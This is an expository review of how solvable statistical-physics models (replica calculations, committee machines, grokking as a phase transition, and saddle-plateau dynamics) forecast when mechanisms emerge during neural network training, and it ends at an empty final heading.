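# Can solvable models from statistical physics predict when a mechanism emerges in training?

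## What is a solvable model, and what would it predict?

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers called weights. An automatic procedure called training adjusts the weights using examples. Researchers who analyse trained networks sometimes find a mechanism (or circuit), a part of the network that carries out an identifiable step of computation, such as looking up the previous word. Some mechanisms form abruptly, after a long stretch of training in which no trace of them is visible.

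Statistical physics derives the behaviour of a gas or a magnet from that of its many particles, and has a well-developed theory of abrupt change. Since Elizabeth Gardner's work in the late 1980s, physicists have used solvable models to apply that theory to neural networks. A solvable model is a simplified network, with a simplified source of data, whose behaviour follows from a small closed set of equations. In favourable cases, the equations can be used before training to predict the point at which a mechanism will appear. Lavie, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Phase Transitions in Attention*, argue that such forecasts would be useful because a model that gains capabilities without warning could move from one risk class to another before anyone has prepared for it.

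### Training, hidden units and attention

Training uses examples with known answers. The loss adds up the network's errors on these examples, usually with a penalty on large weights. Gradient descent computes whether a small increase in each weight would raise or lower the loss, moves all the weights a small step in the direction that lowers it, and repeats. The loss can be pictured as the height of a landscape with one horizontal direction per weight. Training moves downhill until it settles in a valley, which may not be the deepest. The test error, measured on new examples, shows whether the network has learned the rule or only the training examples.

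In a two-layer network the input is a list of d numbers, for instance the brightness of each pixel in an image. Each hidden unit multiplies every input number by a weight of its own, adds the products and passes the sum through a fixed non-linear function σ. The output layer combines the results:

f(x) = a₁σ(w₁·x) + a₂σ(w₂·x) + … + aᵣσ(wᵣ·x)

Here w·x is the sum of each weight times its input. The weights of one hidden unit define a direction in input space, and the unit responds to whatever lies along that direction, which is called its feature. Even with only two hidden units, such a network has two million weights in its first layer if the input is a million numbers.

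Language models use a different design, the transformer, which handles text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), each turned into a list of numbers. Its characteristic component is the attention head, which sets how much each token draws on the others. For a given token, the head computes a score against every token in the sequence. The softmax function turns these scores into positive weights that sum to one by exponentiating each score and dividing by the total. Scores of 2, 0 and 0 become weights of 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11, while scores of 5, 0 and 0 become 0.99 and less than 0.01 each. The head then outputs the weighted average of the tokens, which is a plain average of the whole sequence if all the scores are equal. Training shapes the scores, which can depend on both the tokens and their positions because the model adds a code for position to each token.

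Two attention heads in successive layers can form an induction head, which completes repeated patterns. If "Marie Curie" occurs early in a text and "Marie" occurs again later, the induction head predicts "Curie" as the next word.

1. In the first layer, a copy head attends from each token to the one before it and adds what it finds there. The position of "Curie" now also carries the information that "Marie" came just before.
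2. In the second layer, the induction head starts from the new "Marie", gives a high score to the position that carries "preceded by Marie", and passes on the token at that position, "Curie", as the prediction.

The second step has nothing to match until the first works, so Lavie and colleagues study the copy head alone. In their task, the network must output the previous token at every position. They study this partly because researchers have seen induction heads form abruptly in real language models.

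### From millions of weights to a few numbers

*High-dimensional learning of narrow neural networks* (Cui, 2024) lists what the physicist must specify: a distribution of data, a target function that produces the labels, and a network with its training procedure. The aim is to compute the typical error exactly, including constant factors. The theory that once prevailed in computer science instead bounded the worst-case error, and its bounds fell smoothly as the number of examples grew. Exact calculations for simple networks revealed sudden transitions to perfect performance on new data, which the bounds had missed.

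The target function is usually another network. This known network, the teacher, produces the labels from which a second network, the student, learns. Zdeborová and Krzakala (2015), in *Statistical physics of inference*, favour this set-up because it makes the link to physics most transparent and allows an exact analysis. One can also measure success directly by comparing the student's weights with the teacher's. But the analysis starts from a known rule. They expressly set aside data whose underlying system is unknown, and ordinary text is data of that kind.

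The next step is to take a limit of infinite size, in which the input dimension d and the number of examples n both grow without bound while their ratio α = n/d, the sample complexity, stays fixed. At α = 1.5, a network with 1,000 inputs sees 1,500 examples, and one with 10,000 inputs sees 15,000. Chance averages out in this limit, much as a litre of gas has a definite pressure although its molecules move at random. Cui, Behrens and colleagues (2024) checked this for a single attention head in *A Phase Transition between Positional and Semantic Learning in a Solvable Model*. They trained it at α = 1.5 with d between 10 and 500, thirty times at each size, and the quantities they measured clustered more tightly as d grew.

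Why a handful of numbers can then replace the weights is easiest to see with a student and a teacher that have one unit each. Call their weights w and t. An example x affects the student only through w·x/√d and the teacher only through t·x/√d. If the entries of x are independent Gaussian (bell-curve) random numbers of variance one, these two sums also follow a joint Gaussian distribution, and three quantities determine it completely:

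q = w·w/d, ρ = t·t/d, θ = w·t/d

No other detail of the student's weights affects its expected error. If both units are linear and the error is half the squared difference, the test error is (q − 2θ + ρ)/2. With q = ρ = 1, it equals 1 when the student's direction is orthogonal to the teacher's (θ = 0), 0.1 when θ = 0.9, and 0 when the two directions are the same (θ = 1). A number like θ that summarises the state of the whole network is called an order parameter. A network with several hidden units needs a small table of overlaps, and an attention head needs further entries for the overlap with its position codes, but the number of entries stays finite as d goes to infinity.

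The theory gives self-consistent equations for the values that training produces, with every order parameter appearing on both sides. To solve them, one inserts a guess on the right, computes new values on the left, and repeats until the values stop changing. Different guesses may lead to different solutions, each describing a different place in the loss landscape where training can settle. Cui and colleagues found two solutions in their attention model, one that attends by position and one that attends by meaning. Which of the two is more favourable changes as α grows.

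### The replica method and its gaps

Many of these equations come from the replica method. Physicists give each possible setting of the weights a factor e^(−β × loss), which for large β all but excludes every setting except those with the lowest loss. The sum of these factors over all settings is the partition function Z, and its logarithm yields the training loss and the order parameters. But Z depends on which examples happened to be in the training set, so one needs the average of ln Z over training sets, and averaging a logarithm is hard. Averaging a whole-number power is much easier: Z³ describes three copies, or replicas, of the student that share one training set. The average over examples then depends on the copies only through order parameters, among them the overlaps between one copy and another. With a formula for s copies in hand, one extends it to s = 0 and recovers the logarithm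 from an identity:

average of ln Z = limit, as s → 0, of (average of Zˢ − 1)/s

*New Understanding of the Bethe Approximation and the Replica Method* (2013) and *Finite Size Corrections to Disordered Systems* (2015) identify the same three weak points in the calculation. First, it lets the network grow to infinity before the number of copies shrinks to zero, although the definition takes these limits in the opposite order. Second, it extends a formula known at s = 1, 2, 3 and so on down to zero, but the values at whole numbers do not determine that extension. The method needs the slope at zero, and adding sin(πs) to a function changes that slope by π without changing any of the function's values at whole numbers. Third, the calculation assumes a pattern for the overlaps between copies, in the simplest case that every pair overlaps equally. This symmetric pattern fails at low temperature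 in spin glasses, the disordered magnets for which physicists developed the method, and Giorgio Parisi found the more elaborate pattern that replaces it.

*Injectivity of ReLU networks* (2023) uses the replica method to study when a network layer loses no information. It calls the extension to zero the most heuristic step and describes a rigorous treatment of the method as out of reach. The method nevertheless has a good record. According to *Finite Size Corrections to Disordered Systems*, mathematicians had proved some replica predictions right, sometimes decades later, and none wrong. *The mean field theory of spin glasses* (2009) adds that the rigorous results on spin glasses would probably not exist without the heuristic calculation. *The Role of Pseudo-labels in Self-training Linear Classifiers* (2022) notes that other techniques have later confirmed the replica answer for convex problems,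 whose loss landscape has a single valley.

That last reassurance does not apply to attention, because its loss landscape has several minima. Cui and colleagues derive their equations twice, once with replicas and once through an algorithm whose fixed points match those of gradient descent. The second derivation assumes that the algorithm converges, which they expect to be provable but have not proved. Lavie and colleagues avoid replicas. They average over the network's weights directly and replace the actual training set with its statistical average, an approximation that holds under strong regularisation, where the fit to the data is loose. In both cases, part of the evidence for the theory is its agreement with trained networks.

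### A worked example with one order parameter

Suppose the calculation has reduced a network to a single order parameter m, with m = 0 meaning that the mechanism is absent. The probability of finding the network at m is proportional to e^(−ΛS(m)), where S is an effective loss and Λ is a large number that grows with the size of the system. The larger Λ is, the more tightly this probability concentrates around the lowest point of S. The penalty on large weights favours m = 0, while the data favour a working mechanism. A control parameter is the quantity one varies to shift the balance between these two effects and bring about the change. Below, r stands for that balance and falls as the amount of data rises. The two formulas come from the primer on phase transitions in Lavie and colleagues' appendix, and the numbers used with them here are illustrative.

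The first form is quadratic plus quartic:

S(m) = (r/2)m² + (1/4)m⁴

While r is positive, the only minimum is at m = 0. Once r turns negative, that point becomes a local maximum and two minima appear at m = ±√(−r). They lie at ±0.1 when r = −0.01, at ±0.5 when r = −0.25, and at ±1 when r = −1. The order parameter is exactly zero up to the threshold and grows continuously after it, which makes this a second-order transition. The threshold is sharp, but the mechanism is still weak just beyond it. The minimum at m = 0 also flattens as r falls toward zero, so m fluctuates more and more before the mechanism appears.

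A second form has a negative quartic term and a positive term of sixth order:

S(m) = (r/2)m² − m⁴ + (1/2)m⁶

Now a second valley can form far from m = 0 while the first still exists. The table shows how the second valley changes as r falls. By symmetry, there is an identical one at −m. The barrier is the height of the ridge between the valley at m = 0, where S = 0, and the new one.

| r | Position of the new minimum | S at the new minimum | Barrier seen from m = 0 | Lowest point |
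|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | none | – | – | m = 0 |
| 1.2 | 0.94 | 0.094 | 0.113 | m = 0 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.074 | tie |
| 0.5 | 1.09 | −0.276 | 0.017 | m = 1.09 |
| 0 | 1.15 | −0.593 | 0 | m = 1.15 |

The new valley first appears at r = 4/3 and becomes as deep as the old one at r = 1. There the best solution jumps from m = 0 to m = 1 without taking any value in between, so the transition is first-order. The jump becomes sharper as the size Λ grows. At r = 0.99 the new valley is only 0.005 deeper than the old one. Ignoring the widths of the valleys, this makes the new one about 1.6 times as probable as the old one when Λ = 100, and more than 10²¹ times as probable when Λ = 10,000.

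Between r = 1 and r = 0 the state m = 0 is metastable. It is no longer the best solution, but a barrier still surrounds it and training can stay stuck there, much as very pure water can stay liquid below its freezing point. A first-order transition therefore has two thresholds. At r = 1 there is enough data to make the mechanism the better solution, but every downhill path from the old solution leads to the mechanism only at r = 0. Zdeborová and Krzakala distinguish in the same way, for inference in general, between having enough information to recover an answer and having an efficient way to compute it, and they link this gap to metastability.

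Some fast changes are crossovers rather than either kind of phase transition. If we add a slight tilt, −0.001m, to the quadratic-plus-quartic form, the minimum moves from m = 0.001 at r = 1 through 0.1 at r = 0 to 1.0 at r = −1. The rise is steep but smooth, with no true threshold. On a single measured curve, a crossover can be hard to tell from a phase transition, because every real network is finite and finiteness rounds off the corner or the jump. Enlarging the system distinguishes the two. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) describes how the region of change at a true transition narrows by a definite power of the system's size. The tilted curve keeps its width however large Λ becomes.

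### Four meanings of "when"

"When does the mechanism appear?" has at least four readings, and a model that answers one may have nothing to offer on the others.

Researchers find a threshold in the amount of data by comparing many networks, each trained to the end on a training set of a different size. A threshold in training time is a number of updates within a single run. Data and training time grow together in online learning, where training uses every example once, but even there a theory of the best final solution does not describe how training gets to it. In Cui and colleagues' experiments, gradient descent from a random start could end in either of the two minima or get stuck in a different one. Task variety is a third control parameter. A network may memorise the tasks if its training data contains only a few distinct ones, but may learn to work out a new task from examples if the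 data contains many. The fourth is model size, the usual axis in disputes about "emergent abilities" of language models, where each point on the curve is a separately trained model.

Zhao adds that anyone claiming sudden emergence also has to state the tasks and the scoring rule, because a pass mark can make steady improvement look like a jump. If a score rises by one point with every tenfold increase in model size, and a test reports only whether the score has passed five, the result switches from "fail" to "pass" at a single size even though the underlying ability has risen steadily. An order parameter such as θ is safer to track because it measures the mechanism itself.

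### Three strengths of prediction

Predictions also vary in strength, and Lavie and colleagues' copy head provides an example of each level. The weakest kind specifies only that a mechanism will appear and how. In their theory, the copy pattern appears in a first-order jump when the head uses softmax. Linear attention, a simplified variant that uses the raw scores without softmax, first goes through a second-order transition to uniform averaging, and the copy pattern then appears in a crossover. This kind of prediction depends on the shape of the effective loss and can hold even when the loss's coefficients are considerably wrong.

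A stronger prediction specifies how the timing scales with sequence length L. For softmax attention, the number of training sequences at the jump grows roughly as L ln²L, so going from 25 to 50 tokens should about triple the data requirement, whatever the constant in front. For linear attention, the data needed for the copy pattern grow as L to the power 3/2, which gives a factor of 2.8 over the same doubling. The two laws would therefore be hard to distinguish in experiments on short sequences, and they separate only slowly as L increases.

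The strongest prediction is a number for when the transition happens. Lavie and colleagues predict the softmax jump near 300 training sequences, which matches the networks they trained. To calculate this, they needed the vocabulary size, the noise level and the typical scale of the weights, all of which they had chosen themselves. For the first threshold of linear attention, however, they give about 23 sequences in their theory and about 100 in their description of the experiments. A discrepancy that large doesn't affect the kind of transition, but it would put a forecast of its timing off by a factor of about four.

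## How much data does a two-layer network need before its units specialise?

The committee machine is a two-layer network whose output is the majority vote of its K hidden units. Each unit outputs +1 or −1, the sign of w·x, and the second layer has no adjustable weights. The teacher and student are both committee machines, and the inputs are random Gaussian numbers. The student's hidden units specialise when each aligns with a different unit of the teacher.

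*Statistical Mechanics of Learning in a Large Committee Machine* (Schwarze and Hertz, 1992) applied the replica method to committees in which each unit sees a separate part of the input. *Generalization in large committee machines* (Hertz and Schwarze, 1993) studied the fully connected version, in which every unit sees the whole input, and found that error drops suddenly when the units go from being all alike to being specialised. It used a cruder average than the replica method, but *Discontinuous Generalization in Large Committee Machines* (Schwarze and Hertz, 1993) also found first-order transitions using replicas. *The committee machine* (Aubin, Maillard and colleagues, 2018) later proved the replica formula for a fixed number of hidden units, under one technical assumption, and provided an algorithm that learns the weights.

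### Why the units start out alike

The order parameters of a committee machine form a K × K table, the overlap matrix. The entry in row i and column j is the overlap between the teacher's unit i and the student's unit j. With two hidden units whose teacher weights are independent random numbers of variance one, the diagonal entries are 1 and the others 0 if the student has recovered both units. If the student has recovered the average of the teacher's two weight vectors exactly but nothing else, all four entries are 1/2.

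With few examples, the student can learn only the average of the teacher's weight vectors. Each teacher unit's vote tends to follow its own w·x, so the total tends to follow the sum of the vectors, and even a small training set carries information about that single direction. Only inputs on which the teacher's two units disagree can separate them, and such an example doesn't show which unit voted which way. Until there are enough examples to favour one particular pair of vectors, the best estimate for both units is the same average, so the student's units always vote alike and it does no better than a single unit.

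If the units are linear, the student only has to learn the sum of the teacher's weight vectors. Suppose those vectors are (3, 1) and (1, 3), and the teacher outputs the sum of the two w·x. A student with weights (2, 2) in both units has the same sum, (4, 4), so it gives the same output on every input, and no amount of data can distinguish the two networks. Aubin and colleagues show that specialisation is absent in multi-layer networks as long as the activations stay linear. If each unit instead votes +1 or −1 according to the sign of w·x, a single input such as (1, −2) is enough to distinguish them. The teacher's units compute 1 and −5, so their votes cancel, while both of the student's units compute −2 and vote −1.

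### What the data permit and what an algorithm finds

For two hidden units with Gaussian weights, specialisation begins at α ≈ 2.04 examples per input dimension. The diagonal and off-diagonal overlaps are equal up to this threshold, then the difference between them grows continuously from zero while the error falls quickly. Aubin and colleagues tested this with 10,000 inputs, which puts the threshold at about 20,400 examples, and their algorithm's results closely matched the predicted curves.

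That algorithm, approximate message passing (AMP), keeps an estimate and an uncertainty for every weight and updates them in rounds. Its running time grows only as a power of the network's size, and researchers conjecture that no other algorithm of comparable speed does better on these models. It is also easy to analyse because a small set of equations predicts its overlaps after each round, and the overlaps it converges to are solutions of the replica equations.

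If each weight can only be +1 or −1, AMP needs more data than is necessary in principle to recover the two-unit teacher perfectly. Perfect recovery is possible in principle from α ≈ 1.54, but AMP begins to specialise at 1.58 and recovers the teacher perfectly only at 1.99.

The gap is far larger with many hidden units. The network then has dK weights, so it is more useful to count examples per weight, α/K. In the limit of large K, the specialised solution first exists at 7.17 examples per weight and becomes the best one at 7.65. Up to that point, the lowest achievable error rate levels off at about 0.28, the same error as a student that has learned only the average of the teacher's vectors. The error drops discontinuously at 7.65.

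These two values correspond to r = 4/3 and r = 1 in the one-parameter example of the previous section. Nothing here corresponds to r = 0, where the old valley disappears, because the unspecialised solution remains stable at any fixed number of examples per weight. Hertz and Schwarze reported in 1993 that it stays metastable for arbitrarily large training sets. Aubin and colleagues found that AMP stays at the 0.28 plateau unless the number of examples per dimension grows at least as fast as K². Going from 10 to 100 hidden units therefore multiplies the data that suffice in principle by about 10 and the data that AMP needs by at least about 100.

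A forecast of specialisation therefore has to state which threshold it means. The data threshold applies to every learning method, so it is a good basis for predicting that a mechanism will be absent, but a poor one for predicting that it will be present. For 1,000 inputs and 100 hidden units, the threshold is 765,000 examples, and a network trained on several times as many could still show no specialisation. The algorithmic threshold is more useful to a forecaster, but it holds only for the algorithm in question, and it is only conjectured that no faster algorithm exists.

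The size of this statistical-to-computational gap also depends on the target. Zhang et al. (2026), in *Neural Networks Learn Generic Multi-Index Models near Information-Theoretic Limit*, study targets that depend on the input only through a limited set of hidden directions. They prove that gradient descent on a two-layer network can learn generic targets of this kind with close to the minimum data, provided the first layer trains for more than a fixed number of steps. The early steps amplify the hidden directions until the network recovers the whole space they span.

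### Gradient descent and the memorisation solution

Aubin and colleagues' student averages over all weights compatible with the data. This makes the best possible use of the examples, but people don't train networks this way in practice. *Generalization performance of narrow one-hidden layer networks in the teacher-student setting* (Pérez Ortiz, Nwemadji and colleagues, 2025) analyses a student that minimises a loss with a penalty on large weights. The analysis covers networks with many hidden units but far more inputs, and it allows general activation functions, including ReLU (zero for negative inputs, unchanged for positive ones) and the S-shaped erf.

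They track how closely the student's units match the teacher's, and how closely the units of two students trained separately on the same examples match each other. The equations have three kinds of solution. In the symmetric one, no unit matches any particular unit of the teacher or of the other student. In the specialised one, the students' units match the teacher's and therefore each other's. In the third, which they call memorisation, the two students' units match each other but not the teacher's, because both students have fitted the same training set without finding the rule behind it. Hidden units can therefore take on distinct roles even when the network hasn't learned the rule.

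Pérez Ortiz and colleagues trained networks with 10 hidden units and 500 inputs, or 5,000 weights, on labels without noise. In principle, 5,000 examples are enough for zero error. Gradient descent from a random start reached the specialised solution only at about 2.3 examples per weight for ReLU and 2.5 for erf, or roughly 11,500 and 12,500 examples. The theory predicts the error of each solution well, but it doesn't predict when gradient descent will switch between them, so these two figures come from measurement. The researchers suspect that atypical weight settings that their equations don't cover hold the network back.

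Expressed in examples per weight, the thresholds compare as follows.

| Network and outcome | Data suffice in principle | Algorithm succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 2 voting units, Gaussian weights: specialisation | 1.02 | 1.02 (AMP) |
| 2 voting units, weights of ±1: perfect recovery | 0.77 | 1.00 (AMP) |
| Many voting units: specialisation | 7.65 | grows at least in proportion to K (AMP) |
| 10 ReLU units: zero error in principle, specialisation in practice | 1 | 2.3 (gradient descent) |
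| 10 erf units: zero error in principle, specialisation in practice | 1 | 2.5 (gradient descent) |

The best penalty on large weights also depends on the amount of data. When data are scarce, a strong penalty is best because it keeps the network in the symmetric state and prevents memorisation. Once there are enough examples for the units to specialise, the best penalty drops abruptly to a value weak enough to let them align but still strong enough to discourage memorisation.

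The kind of transition also depends on such choices. With moderate noise in training, ReLU networks specialise continuously and erf networks specialise abruptly. With almost no noise, both specialise abruptly. *Continuous Specialization Transition in the Soft Committee Machine with ReLU Activation* (2026) also finds a continuous transition, in a network that averages the outputs of its hidden units. There the order parameter grows as the square root of the distance from the threshold, as in the quadratic-plus-quartic example. Even the weakest sort of prediction, whether a mechanism will appear gradually or abruptly, therefore requires knowing the activation function and the noise level.

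### Wide and deep networks

All these networks are narrow, with far fewer hidden units than inputs. In *Statistical physics of deep learning* (2025; published in Physical Review X in 2026), Barbier, Camilli and colleagues let the number of hidden units grow in proportion to the number of inputs, d, and allow several layers. The number of weights and the number of examples required then both grow as d².

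A student network can improve a good deal before its units specialise. A ReLU network first learns the best quadratic approximation of the teacher, which combines the teacher's features without separating them. The rest of the teacher's output acts like noise until the student has enough data to recover individual units. With the tanh activation, which has no quadratic part, the error stays flat until the amount of data reaches the specialisation threshold, then falls suddenly.

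Past the threshold, the order in which units specialise depends on how strongly each one affects the teacher's output. If all the output weights are equal, the units specialise together. If the weights take two different magnitudes, the stronger group specialises first and the weaker group specialises at a second threshold, which is barely visible in the total error. If the weights vary continuously, the units specialise in an endless series of small transitions. The error curve can therefore look smooth even when there are many separate thresholds. In networks with two hidden layers, the first layer specialises before the second, and under the equations the second cannot align while the first has no overlap with the teacher.

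To test the theory, Barbier and colleagues used both a sampler, which draws weight settings in proportion to their plausibility, and Adam, a variant of gradient descent. When the sampler started close to the teacher's weights, it matched the specialised solution. From a random start, with equal or discrete output weights, both methods quickly reached an unspecialised plateau and stayed there for a time that grew exponentially with the number of inputs. Making the student five times as wide as the teacher lowered the error of Adam's plateau but did not let the network escape it. For Gaussian output weights, the tests were inconclusive about whether specialisation is hard to reach.

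The theory covers only the end result of training, not the path training takes. According to ICTP's *How AI Learns*, a news item from the physics institute where several of the researchers work, the team next aims to find out whether practical training algorithms can reach the ideal performance. The equations themselves are also in some doubt. For purely quadratic units, a rigorous result rules specialisation out, yet the equations appear to predict it in some narrower networks. The two candidate solutions differ by at most about 1% in the quantity that decides between them, so numerical error may explain the conflict.

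The team also replaced the random inputs with small images of handwritten digits. The predicted error was still accurate except when data were scarce. But a random teacher network still produced the labels, so only the inputs were realistic.

### Grokking as a first-order transition

Grokking, first reported in models trained on simple mathematical tasks, is a sudden improvement on new examples after a long period of poor test accuracy. Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel (2023), in *Grokking as a First Order Phase Transition in Two Layer Networks*, explain it as a first-order transition in what the hidden units represent. Although grokking usually refers to a change during training, they study networks that have trained with noise long enough to reach equilibrium, and their control parameters are the amount of data, the noise and the width of the network.

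Their first teacher has a single direction t. Its output is t·x plus a smaller cubic function of the same quantity. The student has N hidden units with the erf activation, and the order parameter is the overlap of one hidden unit with t. Data, noise and width enter through a single combination:

u = n²s/(v²dN)

Here n is the number of examples, v is the variance of the training noise, and s sets the scale of the output weights. Doubling n has the same effect on u as halving v.

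Rubin and colleagues find three phases as u rises. In the first, every hidden unit's overlap with the teacher's direction fluctuates around zero. The spread of these fluctuations adapts gradually to the task, but no unit represents the teacher's direction. At a critical u, new minima appear near overlaps of +1 and −1, and only some of the units move there. Rubin and colleagues compare this mixed phase to water droplets forming in vapour. Each unit that aligns reduces the remaining error, which weakens the pull on the others, so they do not all align at once. In the third phase, reached with still more data or less noise, only the aligned states remain.

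For their choice of cubic term, the theory puts the transition at u ≈ 30.2. They trained an ensemble of 200 networks at different noise levels, starting with 700 hidden units, 150 inputs and 3,000 examples. With these settings the formula gives a critical noise variance of 0.18, and the measured change sharpened around that value as they enlarged the networks. This is the strongest kind of successful prediction, although it relies on knowing the teacher and every training setting. The 3,000 examples are also far fewer than the roughly half a million that a network with fixed random features would need to learn the cubic part. The trained network needs fewer examples because the linear part, which is easy to learn, leads the hidden units to the direction that the cubic part also depends on.

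The second teacher adds two numbers modulo a prime, a standard task in research on grokking. Rubin and colleagues solve the equations for the prime 401 and find that the mixed phase begins at a noise variance of about 0.227 and ends at about 0.175, while the error falls by 30%. They use an unusual penalty on the weights to make this case solvable, and compare the resulting features with earlier experiments instead of training their own networks.

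The theory has a serious gap as an account of grokking. It replaces sums over the training examples with averages over all possible inputs, which removes the difference between performance on training data and on new data. Rubin and colleagues acknowledge this and report that the same changes in the hidden units occur with finite training sets, where the difference is visible. But grokking's characteristic delay occurs over training time, and an equilibrium theory cannot predict how long it lasts.

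*Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition* (2026) lists a rival explanation in which grokking resembles the slow relaxation of a glass and involves no phase transition. It also warns that late generalisation and sharp reorganisation are not enough to establish the order of a transition. It proposes varying the system's size in a controlled way, measuring the network's internal representation, and ruling out a smooth crossover before testing whether the change is first-order. Rubin and colleagues' experiments on the cubic teacher meet the first two conditions, but they used noise as the control parameter, so they don't show whether grokking during training is the same transition.

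## How long does a two-layer network train before it finds a feature?

Predicting a training time rather than an amount of data requires following the weights from the start of training. *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2013) tracks them exactly for networks without non-linear functions. Such a network can only multiply its input by a matrix, yet its training still shows long plateaus and sudden drops in error.

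### One feature in a linear network

Take one weight a in the first layer and one weight b in the second. The network multiplies its input by ab, and the correct multiplier is s, the strength of the feature. The error is (s − ab)²/2, and gradient descent with small steps changes the weights at the rates

da/dt = b(s − ab) and db/dt = a(s − ab)

Each weight's rate of change contains the other weight as a factor. When both are close to zero, both barely move, however large the error is. If they start equal, their product u = ab obeys

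du/dt = 2u(s − u)

The product grows exponentially while it is small and slows down as it approaches s. Starting from u₀, it reaches half its final value at

t = (1/2s) ln((s − u₀)/u₀)

With u₀ = 0.0001, this gives 4.6 time units for a feature of strength 1 and 15.6 for one of strength 0.25. One time unit is 1 divided by the learning rate (the size of each step), measured in passes through the training set, so at a learning rate of 0.001 the stronger feature takes about 4,600 passes. The table shows how much of each feature the network has learned.

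| Time | Strength 1 | Strength 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| 4 | 23% | 0.3% |
| 6 | 94% | 0.8% |
| 10 | 100% | 6% |
| 15 | 100% | 42% |
| 20 | 100% | 90% |

The stronger feature is almost fully learned before the weaker one is visible. In a single layer, the one weight w obeys dw/dt = s − w, so it changes fastest at the start and gets halfway to its final value in 0.69 time units, whatever the feature's strength s. The plateau in the two-layer network comes from multiplying the two layers together.

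A full linear network contains many such features. If the inputs are uncorrelated and equally variable, the correlations between inputs and outputs split into independent pairs, each linking one input pattern to one output pattern with its own strength s. When the starting weights line up with these pairs, each pair follows the equation above without affecting the others. Random starting weights don't line up, so the features compete for hidden units. Saxe and colleagues simulated this case with 32 input patterns and 1,000 outputs, and the formula still approximated the learning curves reasonably well. It also approximated them for a network with the S-shaped tanh activation, although they expect that agreement to depend on the problem.

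A forecast from this formula needs an accurate value of s but only a rough value of u₀. Halving s roughly doubles the waiting time, while making u₀ a hundred times smaller adds only 2.3 units of time for a feature of strength 1. The rise from 10% to 90% takes 2.2/s units for any small u₀. It therefore looks abrupt only when compared with a long wait, and for any given u₀ the curve is smooth, with no true threshold.

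### The plateau in nonlinear networks

The point a = b = 0 is a saddle, where the landscape is flat but slopes down in some directions away from it. Training slows near a saddle and speeds up once it has moved far enough along a downhill direction.

Nonlinear networks have a less obvious saddle, at which all the hidden units do the same thing. In *Dynamics of On-Line Gradient Descent Learning for Multilayer Neural Networks*, Saad and Solla studied a soft committee machine, which adds up the outputs of its hidden units instead of counting votes. For online learning, they derived exact equations for how the overlaps between student and teacher units change as the number of examples per input grows.

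With three hidden units in both student and teacher, the student quickly reaches a state in which each of its units has the same overlap, about 0.26, with every teacher unit, and the error stays near 0.02. Small random differences between the student units then grow exponentially. At first, this growth raises each student unit's overlap with one teacher unit and lowers its overlaps with the others without changing the error, so the change appears in the overlaps before it appears in the error. Eventually each student unit matches a different teacher unit, and the error falls to zero.

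Saad and Solla's formula gives a time constant of about 22 for three units and about 66 for ten, measured in examples per input multiplied by the learning rate. At a learning rate of 0.1, three units need about 220 examples per input for the differences to grow by a factor of e (2.7). Differences between random starting weights are of order 1/√d for d inputs, so a hundredfold increase in d makes them ten times smaller. In this case, that lengthens the plateau by roughly 500 examples per input.

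This symmetric state is unstable, so training always leaves it eventually, unlike the metastable state of the large voting committees. The two states can produce plateaus that look identical on an error curve, but only the plateau from the unstable state has a predictable end. Equilibrium theory does not predict which kind of plateau occurs. *Phase transitions in soft-committee machines* reports that soft committees with three or more units specialise through a first-order transition as the amount of data grows, yet Saad and Solla's three-unit network, trained online, escapes through an instability.

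### The information exponent

How the plateau grows with the number of inputs depends on the target function. Ben Arous, Gheissari and Jagannath (2020), in *Online stochastic gradient descent on non-convex losses from high-dimensional inference*, worked this out for a single unit learning one direction from Gaussian inputs. Let m be the overlap between the student's direction and the teacher's, with m = 1 for a perfect match. With d inputs, a random start gives an m of about 1/√d, or 0.03 when d = 1,000.

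Near m = 0, the expected loss falls in proportion to mᵏ for some whole number k, called the information exponent. The slope of the loss, and with it the speed of learning, is then proportional to mᵏ⁻¹.

- For k = 1 the speed does not depend on m, and the number of examples needed grows as d.
- For k = 2 the speed is proportional to m. The overlap grows exponentially from its tiny starting value, which takes about d ln d examples.
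- For k = 3 the speed is proportional to m², a factor of only 0.001 at the start with 1,000 inputs. The requirement rises to about d².

For k = 3 and above, the number of updates generally grows as dᵏ⁻¹, up to logarithmic factors. Noise is part of the reason. With exact gradients and a fixed step size, k = 3 would take about d^(3/2) updates instead of roughly d². But each example also changes m at random, and the steps have to be smaller to keep these random changes from overwhelming the signal.

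The exponent k is the lowest degree, above zero, that appears when the activation function is written as a sum of Hermite polynomials (x, x² − 1, x³ − 3x and so on), which are uncorrelated for Gaussian inputs. ReLU has k = 1 and x² has k = 2. The function x³ has k = 1, because it equals (x³ − 3x) + 3x, but x³ − 3x has k = 3. When d = 1,000, removing the linear term raises the number of examples required from the order of a thousand to the order of a million.

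When k is 2 or more, training uses nearly all its examples to reach a first noticeable overlap, and the final descent takes only on the order of d examples. In simulations with 3,000 inputs, Ben Arous and colleagues used 300,000 examples for x² and 90 million for x³ − 3x. For both functions, runs that started at an overlap of 0.5 converged rapidly and followed the predicted curve closely, whereas runs from random starts left the plateau at widely varying times. The exponent therefore predicts how the waiting time scales, but not when a particular run will find the feature.

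### When one feature leads to another

Targets that combine several features can be much easier than their hardest part. Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD learning on neural networks*, compare two targets that depend on four unknown inputs out of d, each either +1 or −1:

z₁z₂z₃z₄ and z₁ + z₁z₂ + z₁z₂z₃ + z₁z₂z₃z₄

For the first, the network must find all four inputs at once, because no smaller group of them carries any information about the output. In the second, z₁ alone correlates with the output. Once the network has found it, the term z₁z₂ makes z₂ easy to find, and so on up the staircase. The leap complexity L is the largest number of new inputs that the network has to find in one go, when the terms are taken in the most favourable order. It is 4 for the first target and 1 for the second. (With Gaussian inputs, powers count too, so x³ − 3x has a leap of 3.)

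Abbe and colleagues conjecture that online training takes about dᴸ⁻¹ steps, or d if L is 1. With 100 inputs, that is on the order of a million steps for the single product and a hundred for the staircase. When they trained a network with 300 hidden units on a target whose four terms require leaps of 1, 4, 4 and 5, the error fell in stages separated by plateaus. They proved a version of the conjecture for a modified training procedure and a class of functions of Gaussian inputs. Their proof of the stage-by-stage pattern requires leaps that increase in size.

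When a feature emerges therefore depends on the other features in the target. If the target is the product of 2k inputs, adding the product of the first k of them cuts the leap from 2k to k. A forecast based only on the harder feature would predict its emergence far too late.

### Reusing examples

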